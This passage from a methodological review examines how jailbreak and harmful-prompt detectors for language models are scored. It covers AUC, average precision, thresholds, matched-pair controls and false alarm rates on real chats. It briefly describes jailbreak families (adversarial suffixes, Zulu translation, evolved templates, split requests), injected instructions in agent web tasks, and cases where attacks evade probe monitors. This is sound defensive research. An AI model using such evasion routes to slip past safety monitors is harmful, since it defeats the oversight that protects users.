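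Lee and colleagues then tried to correct the threshold using only benign prompts. They set it at the 95th percentile of the scores of 100 benign prompts and tested it on the other 100 benign prompts and the 200 harmful ones. Flagging every prompt in this test set would give 67% accuracy, and flagging none would give 33%.

The repair worked very well at some layers and badly at others. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, accuracy was 0.96 to 0.97 at the shallowest depth but only 0.63 to 0.70 at the deepest. The lowest value, 0.45, came from a layer of Qwen2.5-14B. If the false positive rate was at its 5% target, an accuracy of 0.45 means that the probe caught only about 20% of the harmful prompts, while 0.97 means it caught about 98%. Accuracy can be low even when AUC is high, because the threshold that gives a 5% false positive rate can be far from the one that gives the highest accuracy.

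The bag-of-words classifier provides a baseline for the AUCs. It uses only which words a prompt contains and how unusual they are, with no information from the language model. The frozen probe had a higher AUC in 67 of the 72 tests, but this comparison is biased toward the probe because it was trained on the same prompts used to test it, while the bag-of-words figure comes from cross-validation.

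A stricter test on Llama-3.1-8B used separate prompts for training, setting the threshold and testing. The frozen probe's AUC ranged from 0.824 to 0.942, so its lowest value was barely above the bag-of-words baseline's 0.813. Resetting the threshold raised average balanced accuracy from 0.60 to 0.71, and the false positive rate on new benign prompts was between 4% and 9%.

The surviving separation is also weak evidence about safety training, because most of it was already there after pretraining. For three of the six models, Lee and colleagues also tested the base version, which had never been trained to refuse. Probes on the base versions reached AUCs of 0.907 to 0.944, compared with 0.946 to 0.976 for the versions with safety training. A damaged model also answers harmful prompts even when its activations still separate them from benign ones.

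Like fine-tuning, changes to the prompts can move scores. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026) reports that when prompts are reworded or otherwise altered without changing their meaning, F1 under a fixed decision rule falls more than the score's AUC. Resetting the threshold on benign prompts helps only if they resemble later benign prompts. When the benign prompts changed, a threshold set this way caught 3% of the harmful prompts in WildJailbreak, while one chosen with the test labels would have caught 25%. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) describes a probe with an AUC of 0.933 whose threshold was meant to block 1% of ordinary instructions but blocked 26% of the benign prompts in the benchmark.

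### High AUC, low average precision

Some studies also report average precision, a measure of ranking that can be low even when AUC is high. When prompts are ranked from the highest score to the lowest, the precision at each prompt is the share of prompts down to that point that are harmful. Average precision is the mean of the precision values at the harmful prompts. It is the usual estimate of the area under the precision–recall curve, which papers call AUPRC or PR-AUC.

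In the running example, the order is H H H B B H B B B B. Precision is 1 at each of the first three harmful prompts and 4/6 at the fourth, so average precision is (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.667)/4 = 0.917. It equals the AUC here by coincidence. With ten copies of each benign prompt, the fourth harmful prompt would come after 20 benign ones instead of two, so precision at that point would be 4/24. Average precision would drop to 0.79, while AUC would stay at 0.917.

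The dependence on prevalence comes from precision itself. If a share π of the prompts is harmful,

precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR).

The ROC curve fixes TPR and FPR, but the result still depends on π. Numerical integration gives the following values for a detector with normal scores, equal spreads and a d of 2 on large test sets.

| Prevalence | AUC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
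| 90% | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| 50% | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 10% | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| 1% | 0.92 | 0.27 |
| 0.1% | 0.92 | 0.06 |

A score unrelated to harm has an AUC of about 0.5 at any prevalence, but its average precision in a large test set roughly equals the prevalence. An average precision of 0.27 is therefore 27 times the chance level at a prevalence of 1%, but worse than chance at 50%.

*The Geometry of Jailbreaks*, a Dartmouth College project by Xu, reports an AUC of 0.960 beside an average precision of 0.587. Its detector scores a model's responses, not the prompts, to separate compliance with harmful requests from refusal. The test set had 14 cases of compliance and 226 refusals. The lower figure is probably due more to the rarity of compliant responses than to their wide scatter, which is Xu's explanation. Under the equal-spread normal model, an AUC of 0.960 gives an average precision of about 0.96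 when the classes are equal in size, but only about 0.73 at this test set's prevalence of 5.8%.

Xu also gives an accuracy of 0.883 and an F1 of 0.481. The only whole-number counts that fit both figures are 13 of the 14 compliant responses caught and 27 of the 226 refusals wrongly flagged. Those counts give a TPR of 93% and an FPR of 12%, but the accuracy is lower than the 94% a detector would get by never flagging anything, and only about a third of the flags are correct.

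The gap is wider still in Luo and Gowda (2026), *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection*. They trained a word-based classifier to recognise harmful outputs. On outputs from Google's Gemma, about 2% of which were harmful, the AUC was 0.670 and the average precision was 0.051. On outputs from distilgpt2, an older model with little safety training, the figures were 0.702 and 0.180. They conclude that better safety training makes harmful outputs both rarer and harder to detect.

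The Gemma data can't support that because they contain only four harmful outputs, which at 2% implies about 200 outputs in all. The standard error of the AUC is therefore about 0.15, so neither its difference from distilgpt2's AUC nor its difference from 0.5 means much. In small samples, even a random ranking has an expected average precision above the prevalence, because one harmful output ranked high by chance raises it a lot. For four harmful outputs among 200, the expected value is 0.044, only slightly below the reported 0.051.

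A high prevalence has the opposite effect. In the study by Lan and colleagues, 88% of the prompts are attacks, so a useless score would have an average precision of 0.88. The smaller Prompt Guard model has 0.908 in that study, far above the 0.587 of Xu's detector, even though its AUC is lower (0.714 versus 0.960). Lan and colleagues note that prevalence partly explains their high values.

Average precision is still useful because, unlike AUC, it shows how many of the highest-scoring prompts are harmful, which matters to someone who has to review flagged prompts. But the result holds only for the prevalence of harmful prompts in the test set, so a paper that reports average precision should report the prevalence next to it.

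### What published studies print

Several studies report both AUC and accuracy, or enough numbers to calculate them. The right-hand column below shows the accuracy of the better of two trivial rules, flagging every prompt and flagging none.

| Detector | Harmful / benign | AUC | Accuracy | Trivial rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 judge (Lan and colleagues) | 41,981 / 5,630 | 0.897 | 83% | 88% |
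| Frozen probes (Lee and colleagues) | 200 / 200 | 0.750–0.995 | 50–95% | 50% |
| Response detector (Xu) | 14 / 226 | 0.960 | 88% | 94% |

Accuracy and AUC give a consistent picture when the classes are about equal in size and the threshold suits the scores. *Reflex-Guard* (2026), which describes a fast prompt filter, reports an accuracy of 0.954 and an AUC of 0.990 for its best classifier. Its precision and recall imply that about half the test prompts were harmful. Under the equal-spread normal model, the highest balanced accuracy possible with an AUC of 0.990 is 95%, so the threshold is about as good as the scores allow.

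*Beyond the Prompt* (2026), on jailbreak detection for language models that don't generate text strictly from left to right, also reports accuracy and AUC that agree. Its prompt classifiers have accuracies of 0.966 to 0.990 and AUCs above 0.98. This agreement is reassuring, and readers can see it only because the paper reports both measures.

Other studies print AUC with error rates at a stated threshold, which is more informative than accuracy because it doesn't depend on the class ratio. In *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), two prompt-injection detectors have nearly equal AUCs of 0.82 and 0.83 on one test set. At a threshold of 0.5, both flag 20% of the benign prompts, but one catches 59% of the attacks and the other 73%. (Accuracy at 0.5 can also hide a real improvement in ranking.)

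Some tables contain AUC alone. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) lists the AUC of its probes on nine collections of malicious prompts, each compared with the same benign prompts. For Llama, the AUC ranges from 0.800 to 0.983 before the researchers add anything to the prompts. Comparing these AUCs is a fair way to show which attacks are hard to separate from benign prompts, but it can't show whether one threshold would work for all nine collections.

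It is better to report AUC with a confidence interval. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) does so for each detector, based on 2,000 attacks and 1,000 benign prompts built from the same templates. Prosvirnin and colleagues tested 313 harmful prompts and 320 alarming but harmless ones. They report an AUC of 0.975 (confidence interval 0.965 to 0.984) for Gemma 2 9B and 0.593 (0.544 to 0.640) for a model whose refusals had been deliberately removed.

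Prosvirnin and colleagues also compare these AUCs with how the models behave, which is a different check from accuracy. A version of Qwen3-4B with extra safety training has an AUC of 0.976, almost the same as Gemma's, but an automatic grader rated 35% of the Qwen model's answers to the forbidden requests as harmful, compared with 2% of Gemma's. They suspect that the grader mistakes the Qwen model's long, safe alternatives for harmful help, so the true gap may be smaller.

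A few studies leave out AUC because a detector returns only a verdict. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for prompt-injection detectors, omits it for Prompt Guard 2 and Llama Guard 3, which it describes as not providing a suitable continuous score. But Lan and colleagues computed an AUC for Prompt Guard 2 from its attack probability, and Mishra and colleagues derived a score from Llama Guard 3's log-probabilities. AUC has to be left out only when users can't see a model's probabilities. *PIDS-Bench* also reports the false positive rate on a test set of 1,472 hard benign prompts, because separation can't be measured without attacks to compare them with.

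D, U and d turn up mostly in neighbouring research:

- *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) uses D to compare two sets of activations along a direction that researchers add to a model to change its behaviour.
- Patel, Mehta and Blackburn (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Antisemitism*, print D with stars for significance, but the scores they compare measure how much a model's explanations vary. One D of 0.03 has a star, although the two curves are never more than three percentage points apart.
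- *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations* (2025) applies the Mann–Whitney test to ratings of how harmful a model's responses are, on a scale from 1 to 5.
- *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* comes close to Cohen's d, because its readings in benign standard deviations amount to Glass's delta if the benign average is zero.

Six searches of the preprint server arXiv found no study of prompt detection that reports AUC, U, D and Cohen's d together, with or without accuracy, but six searches are too few to show how common different reporting practices are. Readers can calculate U if a paper gives AUC and both class sizes. D and d are harder to recover, but anyone can compute all four measures, and the accuracy at any threshold, from a published file of scores and labels.

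## Control experiments: what the separation is a separation of

A file of scores and labels can't show what the scores depend on. AUC, U, D and Cohen's d all measure how much the scores of two collections of prompts differ, whatever the cause. Harmful and benign collections usually differ in topic, length, format and source as well as in harm, and a score that depends on any of these will separate them.

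*Measuring the Wrong Thing* reports an extreme case, using simple text encodings that turn readable words into strings of odd characters. When only the harmful prompts were encoded, a score based on how evenly a prompt uses different characters had an AUC of 0.997 to 1.000. That score uses no language model and no information about harm, and its AUC on unencoded prompts was 0.513. The detector under study, which reads a language model's attention, also seemed to work on encoded prompts, with AUCs of 0.85 to 0.89. But its AUC fell to between 0.50 and 0.52 when the benign prompts were encoded too, because it had been detecting the encoding.

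A control experiment removes a difference like this one, or makes it equal in both classes, and measures how much separation is left.

### Changing the benign prompts

The easiest control is to keep the detector and the harmful prompts and replace the benign ones. Tsatsos did this with the linear probes described earlier, training them on XSTest and using 655 toxic OR-Bench requests as the harmful class. The probes had AUCs of 0.944 to 0.998 against 500 ordinary Alpaca instructions, and 0.669 to 0.840 against 1,319 harmless OR-Bench requests that sound harmful.

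| Detector | AUC, XSTest | AUC, OR-Bench hard benign | Toxic flagged | Hard benign flagged | Alpaca flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.747 | 67% | 29% | 3% |
| Probe, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.669 | 59% | 35% | 1% |
| Probe, Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.702 | 70% | 42% | 3% |
| Probe, Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.840 | 81% | 29% | 0% |
| Text-only classifier | 0.728 | 0.640 | – | – | – |

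The text-only classifier in the last row uses short sequences of characters and nothing from inside a language model. It does poorly on XSTest because the same alarming words appear in both classes. For example, XSTest pairs a prompt about how to kill a Python process (a running program) with one about how to kill a person. The probes beat the text-only classifier on XSTest by 0.15 to 0.20, so they must capture something beyond vocabulary. On OR-Bench their advantage is 0.03 to 0.20, and for Llama the two confidence intervals overlap.

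These probes therefore partly detect how harmful a prompt sounds. Some of the apparent errors may be labelling errors, though, because the labels come from OR-Bench's own moderation process and Tsatsos had no independent check on them.

Changing the benign prompts can even reverse a score. Nikolenko and colleagues use one of a model's middle layers to measure how uncertain the model is about the next word at each point in a prompt. One of their scores is the share of steps at which this uncertainty falls (or rises, for Gemma). They averaged this score's AUC over three collections of harmful prompts.

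| Model | Benign prompts from UltraChat and WildJailbreak | Benign prompts from JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.941 | 0.348 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.941 | 0.347 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.759 | 0.436 |

They attribute the drop to overlap, since JailbreakBench's benign prompts resemble harmful ones. But overlap alone would not lower the AUC below 0.5. With StrongREJECT as the harmful collection, Llama's AUC was 0.090, which means that the benign prompts outscored the harmful ones in 91% of pairs. This strong separation in the wrong direction probably comes from something other than harm, such as length or sentence structure.

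Nikolenko and colleagues leave a comparison with length and wording baselines to future work, but one result in their appendix hints that length matters. In Llama, the highest first-layer uncertainty anywhere in the prompt has an average AUC of 0.930 on the easier benign prompts, and a maximum tends to grow with the number of words. Some labels are also debatable. One "benign" JailbreakBench prompt they print asks for an email that gets a user to enter login credentials.

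This score separated harmful prompts from WildJailbreak's benign prompts more easily than from UltraChat's ordinary conversations, even though WildJailbreak's benign prompts imitate the style of jailbreaks. A collection designed to be hard is therefore not necessarily hard for every detector.

None of this makes ordinary benign prompts an unfair test. Nikolenko and colleagues point out that routine requests are what a deployed system mostly receives, and they describe their score as relative to a chosen set of benign prompts. If a share h of benign traffic is hard, the AUC on the mixture is exactly

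AUC = (1 − h) × AUC on ordinary prompts + h × AUC on hard prompts,

because AUC is an average over benign prompts. Take a detector with an AUC of 0.99 on ordinary prompts and 0.70 on hard ones. If 1% of benign traffic is hard, its overall AUC is 0.987, and the easy test gave nearly the right answer. At 20% it is 0.932. A homework helper and a tool for security analysts would have very different values of h, so a paper that reports one AUC for each benign collection is more useful than one that pools them.

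False alarm rates show the weakness on hard prompts more clearly than AUC does. At its default threshold, the Llama probe in Tsatsos's study flags 1% of ordinary benign prompts and 35% of hard ones. If hard prompts make up 5% of benign traffic, they cause about two thirds of the false alarms (1.75 of the 2.7 expected per 100 benign prompts). Most of the people affected would have a legitimate reason to write about dangerous things.

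### Simple baselines and matched appearance

Another control measures how well a detector could do without understanding the content. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, applied it to AI agents that operate a computer and read web pages, where an attacker can plant instructions. They replayed recorded web tasks through Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images and text, and inserted malicious instructions in one of three places. For each place, they trained a linear probe to tell altered steps from clean ones.

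The baseline was a logistic regression on four numbers: the step's position in the task, the task's length, the prompt's length, and how much longer the prompt was than the clean version of the same step.

| Where the instruction appears | AUC of the probe | AUC of the four numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Visible banner on the screenshot | 0.998 | 0.614 |
| Text describing the page's structure | 0.705 | 1.000 |
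| Text returned by a tool | 0.771 | 1.000 |

The two values of 1.000 are guaranteed, because any inserted text makes the prompt longer than its clean version, and a clean step is never longer than itself. A real detector couldn't use this length difference, because it would need the clean version too. The baseline shows that the test can't distinguish a detector of malicious text from a detector of added text. It doesn't prove that the probes rely on length, and they did worse than length alone.

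Li and colleagues also compared the malicious text with harmless text of roughly the same length. The probes scored the harmless text higher in 70% of the tasks for page structure and 85% for tool output.

The four numbers can't explain the AUC of 0.998 for visible banners, because a banner in an image adds almost no text to the prompt. As controls for the banners, the researchers rendered three substitutes on the same screenshots, in the same position and colour, and scored them with the same probe. Substitutes that contained text also used the same font.

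| Substitute for the malicious banner | AUC, substitute against clean steps | AUC, malicious banner against substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | 0.998 | 0.489 |
| Harmless instruction | 0.993 | 0.718 |
| Coloured box without text | 0.691 | 0.990 |

The probe separates gibberish from clean screenshots as well as it separates malicious instructions from clean screenshots, but it can't separate gibberish from malicious instructions. Most of the 0.998 therefore reflects the presence of a banner with text on it.

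Li and colleagues leave open the possibility that the probe still responds partly to meaning. The malicious banner outscored the harmless instruction in 18 of the 20 test tasks, which would be very unlikely by chance, but the researchers used only five different harmless instructions, and something about those five could explain this. The gibberish also kept the punctuation and capital letters of the attacks, so it may have looked more like an attack than random text would. With 20 tasks, the interval around 0.489 runs from 0.33 to 0.65.

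When the harmless banner matched the malicious one in appearance, the probe separated it from clean screenshots with an AUC of 0.993. The control in the original plan used a harmless banner with the same shape as the malicious one but a different colour, length and style. The AUC was then only 0.537, which had suggested that the probe did not respond to harmless banners.

### Matched pairs

Researchers can also match harmful and benign prompts by topic. *The Entanglement Wall* uses pairs of requests about the same subject, where one asks for help with harm, such as deploying a malicious program, and the other asks for help with legitimate work, such as analysing that program. A language model drafted the pairs, and the study's author reviewed each one by hand. The main set has 70 pairs, and three further sets bring the total to 450.

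The score is the position of a prompt's activations along the line from the average Alpaca prompt to the average AdvBench prompt. Across five models, its AUC was 0.996 to 0.999 for separating new AdvBench prompts from XSTest's safe prompts, but only 0.701 to 0.860 on the matched pairs. The AUCs of two classifiers that use only words or characters fell further, from 0.976 and 0.987 to 0.535 and 0.567.

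The first of these comparisons used XSTest's safe prompts, which are full of alarming words, yet a text-only classifier still separated them almost perfectly from AdvBench's harmful prompts. In Tsatsos's study, the best text-only classifier reached only 0.728 on XSTest. The training data differed, but so did the harmful prompts. Tsatsos used XSTest's own unsafe prompts, which share their wording with the safe ones, while AdvBench's were written by other people in a different style. Hard benign prompts become much easier to separate from harmful ones when the harmful prompts come from a different source.

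The harmful request outscored its harmless twin in 58 to 65 of the 70 pairs (83% to 93%), which is better than the AUC suggests. The two measures can differ because AUC also compares requests about different topics. Suppose a harmful request about malware scores 0.9 and its twin 0.8, while a harmful request about tax scores 0.5 and its twin 0.4. The harmful request scores higher in both pairs, but the AUC is 0.75 because the harmless malware request outscores the harmful tax request. A threshold low enough to flag both harmful requests must also flag the harmless one about malware.

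The study set each threshold to catch about 95% of AdvBench prompts. On the matched pairs, these thresholds caught 94% to 100% of the harmful requests but also blocked 69% to 99% of their harmless counterparts. The same thresholds blocked at most 1.2% of XSTest's safe prompts. Even with thresholds chosen on other matched pairs, balanced accuracy was only 67% to 77%.

Other classifiers trained on the same AdvBench and Alpaca prompts had the opposite problem. They blocked at most 21% of the twins but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful requests.

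The models' activations do contain the information needed to tell apart the two prompts in a matched pair. On the three models tested this way, classifiers trained on matched pairs reached AUCs of 0.980 to 0.995 on held-out pairs. A classifier trained on AdvBench and Alpaca can separate the two datasets by topic or style, so there is little pressure for it to learn this distinction.

Matched pairs remove many of the differences between collections, but part of the improvement may still come from wording. A classifier that only counts words and word pairs also reached an AUC of 0.955 after training on matched pairs, so the harmful and harmless prompts must differ consistently in vocabulary. An AI judge found that the topic matched in 93% of pairs, but the form of the request matched in only 72%.

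### New sources

A detector that has learned the quirks of its training collections should fail on other collections. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tested this on seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. They trained probes to distinguish Alpaca's benign instructions from one of two harmful collections, BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new prompts from the same collections.

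On other collections, the probes correctly classified 79% to 95% of Dolly's benign prompts but detected only 0% to 31% of HarmBench's harmful prompts and 0.4% to 43% of AdvBench's. Wang and colleagues say accuracy fell by 15 to 99 percentage points, although on Dolly it sometimes fell by as little as 4.

These figures are accuracies on collections with a single class, so the HarmBench figure is the true positive rate at a fixed threshold. The probes could rank prompts much better than it suggests, as the frozen probes of Lee and colleagues did. But the threshold can't be the only problem, because in 9 of the 14 combinations of model and training set, the probe flagged a larger share of Dolly's benign prompts than of HarmBench's harmful ones. One probe on Gemma-3-27B flagged 10% of Dolly and nothing in HarmBench. A tenth of the benign prompts therefore outscored every harmful one, so the AUC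 for that comparison is at most 0.90.

Grammar may be part of the explanation. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while Alpaca consists mostly of instructions. A probe could do well in training by classifying questions as harmful and instructions as benign. It would then misclassify AdvBench's harmful prompts as benign, because they are instructions.

To look for such cues directly, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of prompts with something innocent while keeping the grammar and length, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes classified only 8% to 37% of these cleaned prompts as benign. They then had GPT-4o rephrase the cleaned prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench without changing their meaning, and the probes classified 83% to 100% of the rephrased prompts as benign.

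This is good evidence that the probes react strongly to phrasing, but weaker evidence that they react to nothing else, because swapping single words can produce sentences unlike anything in the training data. Rephrasing the harmful prompts in the same way would be a useful further test, since a probe that depends only on phrasing should then classify them as benign too.

The paper also reports that a naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, reached 84% to 100% accuracy on prompts from the training collections, mostly above 95%. Those collections are therefore easy to separate by vocabulary, but this doesn't show that the probes use vocabulary, since two classifiers can reach the same accuracy by different means. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of XSTest's safe prompts, which is a more direct sign that they do. The probes in *The Entanglement Wall* flagged almost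 none of the same prompts, so results on XSTest also depend heavily on the training data and the threshold.

The models classified prompts more accurately than their probes did. When Wang and colleagues directly asked three of the models whether a prompt was harmful, the models answered correctly for 96.5% to 100% of the prompts in each of four collections.

Not every probe fails on a new source. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Safety Probes*, tested probes for harmful requests on a collection not used in training. The probes had AUCs of 0.873 to 0.886, against 0.607 for a classifier based on words. These results show that a probe can keep much of its ability to rank unfamiliar prompts, and that this ability can depend on more than the words. They are consistent with the low accuracies that Wang and colleagues found at a fixed threshold.

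### From harmful requests to harmful answers

Even a score that responds only to harm may not show which prompts are dangerous, because a model refuses many harmful requests. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* tested whether the prompts with the highest scores are the most likely to produce harmful answers. It used 100 harmful and 100 benign requests from JailbreakBench, each in a plain version and one with jailbreak wording. Llama-3.1-8B answered them all, and Llama Guard 3 judged the answers.

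With the jailbreak wording, 27% of harmful requests got a harmful answer, up from 5%. The score's AUC for harmful against benign requests fell from 0.936 to 0.803, so the score detected harmful requests less well when they were more likely to succeed.

The researchers then compared the 27 successful attacks with the 73 that failed. The AUC was 0.220, with an interval of 0.109 to 0.343, so a successful attack scored higher than a failed one in only 22% of pairs. A natural explanation is that a model refuses when it detects harm, so the attacks that succeed are those whose harm it detects least. The researchers similarly hypothesise that jailbreak wording weakens the features the score relies on and separately makes the model more compliant. The plain requests show the same reversal (AUC 0.128), but only five of them succeeded.

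A filter built on this score would mostly block attacks that fail anyway. With a threshold meant to flag 5% of benign prompts, it blocked 31 of the 73 failed attacks and 4 of the 27 successful ones. It still did better than random blocking, because it flagged 15% of the successful attacks but only about 6% of the benign prompts.

The reversal appears with more than one model, but not in every comparison. Three versions of the score, each computed on a different model, were compared with the answers of all three models. In six of the nine combinations, the interval for the AUC was entirely below 0.5, and in none was it entirely above. Against Mistral's answers, most of the AUCs were close to 0.5. Llama Guard 3, used as a detector on the prompts, was good at recognising harmful requests, but its AUC for predicting which harmful prompts with jailbreak wording would succeed was 0.507.

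Prompts do contain information about success. A classifier trained to predict outcomes from the same internal features reached an AUC of 0.930 on those prompts and 0.725 on WildJailbreak. All these results depend on AI judges. A second judge counted only 14 of the 27 successes as harmful, although the score's AUC under that judge's labels was again 0.220.

Li, Yang and colleagues also measured both targets. Probes for harmful requests predicted whether the request was harmful with an AUC of 0.98 and whether the answer was harmful with an AUC of 0.83. A pool of safety classifiers that could also read the answers had AUCs of 0.90 and 0.84 on the same two targets.

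An AUC of 0.83 for predicting harmful answers is less impressive than it looks if the test includes benign prompts, which rarely lead to harmful answers. Suppose 27 of 100 harmful prompts and none of 100 benign prompts produce a harmful answer, and a score ranks every harmful prompt above every benign one. If the score orders the harmful prompts at random, its expected AUC is still (100 + 0.5 × 73)/173, or 0.79, because the 173 prompts that produce no harmful answer include the 100 benign ones. Even if the 27 successful attacks outscore only 22% of the 73 failed ones on average, which is worse than chance, the AUC is 0.67. The AUC within the harmful class measures whether the score predicts which attacks succeed, and in these two cases it would be 0.5 and 0.22.

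Li, Yang and colleagues trained a new set of probes to predict whether the model's answer would be harmful, using only the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model wrote anything. On Llama, the AUC was 0.983 overall and 0.973 among harmful requests alone. On three other models, the overall AUC ranged from 0.889 to 0.938. One request for a graphic depiction of domestic violence scored 0.998 on a probe for harmful requests but 0.069 on the probe for harmful answers, and Llama refused it.

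Probes for answers can also rely on shortcuts. In the first round of the study, prompts carried item numbers that correlated with the labels, and the same requests appeared in both training and test data. The new probes avoid both problems. In another part of the study, which varied the persona in the conversation, the length of Llama's answer predicted the outcome with an AUC of 0.995, compared with 0.728 for the probe-based score. AI judges again supplied the labels, and they often disagreed with each other on conversations in which a user presses the model to agree.

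A score built to detect harmful prompts may still do so even if it fails to predict whether a model will give a harmful answer. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* notes that its own results do not show that detectors fail to recognise harmful prompts. Harmful intent is a property of the prompt, while whether the prompt gets a harmful answer also depends on the model, how it generates the answer and who judges it. A company that wants to warn or suspend users who keep asking for harmful things needs to measure intent, whether or not the model refuses. Intent labels also stay the same across models, while outcome labels have to be collected again for each one. In that study, for example, Llama gave harmful answers to 5% of the plainly worded harmful requests and Mistral to 68%.

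## Tests at fixed false positive rates and on real user traffic

A company that screens prompts has to choose a score threshold for flagging them, and because nearly all its users write harmless prompts, the threshold must flag only a small share of those. A high AUC or D doesn't guarantee that a detector catches harmful prompts at such a threshold. Suppose 98% of benign prompts score below every harmful prompt and the other 2% score above every one. A random harmful prompt outscores a random benign one 98% of the time, so AUC is 0.98. A threshold just below the harmful scores flags all the harmful prompts and 2% of the benign ones, so D is also 0.98. But if the company can accept an FPR of only 1%, the threshold has to be above every harmful score, and the detector catches no harmful prompts.

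With normal scores of equal spread, the same AUC would mean a TPR of 72% at that FPR. Without that assumption, AUC guarantees very little. The ROC curve never falls, so its height up to an FPR of f is at most the TPR at f, and beyond that it is at most 1. The area is therefore at most f × TPR + (1 − f), which gives

TPR at an FPR of f ≥ 1 − (1 − AUC)/f.

At an FPR of 1%, this lower bound is above zero only if AUC exceeds 0.99. An AUC of 0.995 guarantees a TPR of at least 50%.

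### Precision with one harmful prompt in a thousand

A filter with a good TPR at a low FPR can still produce mostly false alarms. If a filter catches 75% of harmful prompts at an FPR of 1%, and one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, then out of a million prompts it flags 750 of the 1,000 harmful ones and 9,990 of the 999,000 benign ones. Its precision is 750/10,740, or about 7%. If reviewers spent one minute on each flagged prompt, they would need 179 hours to find those 750. With the same TPR, precision would be 43% at an FPR of 0.1% and 88% at 0.01%.

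*PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) applies this reasoning to prompt injection. Injections usually arrive in documents or other data that an application passes to a model. People chatting directly with a model have little reason to attack themselves, so a provider that screens all its traffic will find injections in very little of it. The paper therefore compares detectors at an FPR of 0.1%. Its own detector catches 65.3% of the injections in its benchmark, compared with 9.4% for the best earlier one. If one input in 1,000 contained an injection, their precision would be about 40% and 9%, respectively.

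TPR at a low FPR does not account for prevalence. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) criticises this omission in privacy research. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends relating false positives to the amount of benign data, so that readers can see the workload they create. The precision a company needs depends on what it does with flagged prompts. A precision of 7% may be fine if the company only sends them to a second, slower classifier, but not if it suspends the people who wrote them.

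### Thresholds from curated prompts, tried on real chats

Tehabsim and colleagues tested whether thresholds set on curated prompts keep their intended FPR on real chats. They used four detectors that read a language model's internal state:

- MTK compares a prompt, layer by layer, with 800 benign and 800 malicious reference prompts.
- The linear probe learns from the same 1,600 prompts.
- GradSafe compares a prompt's gradients, which show how training on it would change the model, with those of known safe and unsafe prompts.
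- HiddenDetect looks for signs of refusal in the model's activations.

They also included a simple baseline, windowed perplexity, which measures how improbable stretches of the text are to a language model. They ran all five on four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and set each threshold to flag 5% of a sample of 200 Dolly prompts. The table shows how many of 500 benign ToxicChat prompts the same thresholds flagged.

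| Detector | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Windowed perplexity | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

Chance could explain some of the excess, because with only 200 prompts to set the threshold, the FPR could reach about 9% even on new prompts of the same kind. But 16 of the 20 rates were higher than that. On WildChat, a second collection of real chats, 19 of the 20 rates were above 5%.

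MTK thresholds based on equally small samples of ToxicChat gave lower FPRs, so the small sample is not the main problem. Dolly prompts get lower scores than real messages. For MTK and the probe, one likely reason is that their benign reference prompts include other Dolly prompts. Thresholds set on one collection of real chats worked better on the other, though not perfectly.

Resetting the thresholds on ToxicChat lowered MTK's FPR to between 3.2% and 5.4%, but the detectors then caught far fewer attacks. MTK's average TPR on Llama-2 fell from 96.5% to 57%, and GradSafe's on Mistral fell from 75% to 35%.

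### High AUC, low detection

Tehabsim and colleagues used twelve families of jailbreak, and the averages don't show the large differences between them. These are some of MTK's results with the threshold reset on ToxicChat. Each row covers 500 attacks.

| Attack | Model | AUC | TPR at a nominal 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAA | Llama-3 | 0.918 | 0.2% |
| Zulu | Llama-2 | 0.902 | 3.4% |
| AutoDAN | Mistral | 0.925 | 10.8% |
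| SAA | Llama-2 | 0.942 | 11.4% |
| DrAttack | Mistral | 0.928 | 12.4% |
| AutoDAN | Llama-3 | 0.984 | 95.6% |
| SAA | Mistral | 0.981 | 100% |

SAA wraps a request in a template and adds a string of characters chosen to make the model comply. The Zulu attack translates the request into Zulu, AutoDAN evolves jailbreak templates, and DrAttack splits the request into parts.

On Llama-3, MTK caught one of the 500 SAA prompts at an FPR of 3.2%. Under the normal model with equal spreads, an AUC of 0.918 would give a TPR of about 55% at that FPR. The result for SAA on Llama-2 is close to the made-up example at the start of this section. When the FPR rises from 5.4% to 7.6%, which is eleven more false alarms on 500 benign prompts, the TPR rises from 11% to 100%.

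The SAA prompts are all versions of a single request, so 500 of them are weak evidence about SAA attacks in general. Tehabsim and colleagues so built 850 more, each with a different request. MTK caught 11% of these on Llama-2, 0.7% on Llama-3 and 2% on Vicuna. Without the added characters, it caught 94% and 97% of the same requests on the two Llama models, so those characters account for most of the misses on those models.

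Results like MTK's are common. In 11 of the 16 combinations of model and internal detector, at least one family of 50 or more attacks had an AUC of 0.85 or higher but a TPR below 20%. A few other failures do show up in AUC. HiddenDetect's AUC for SAA on Llama-3 was 0.09, so when a benign prompt was paired with an attack, it ranked the benign prompt higher about 91% of the time.

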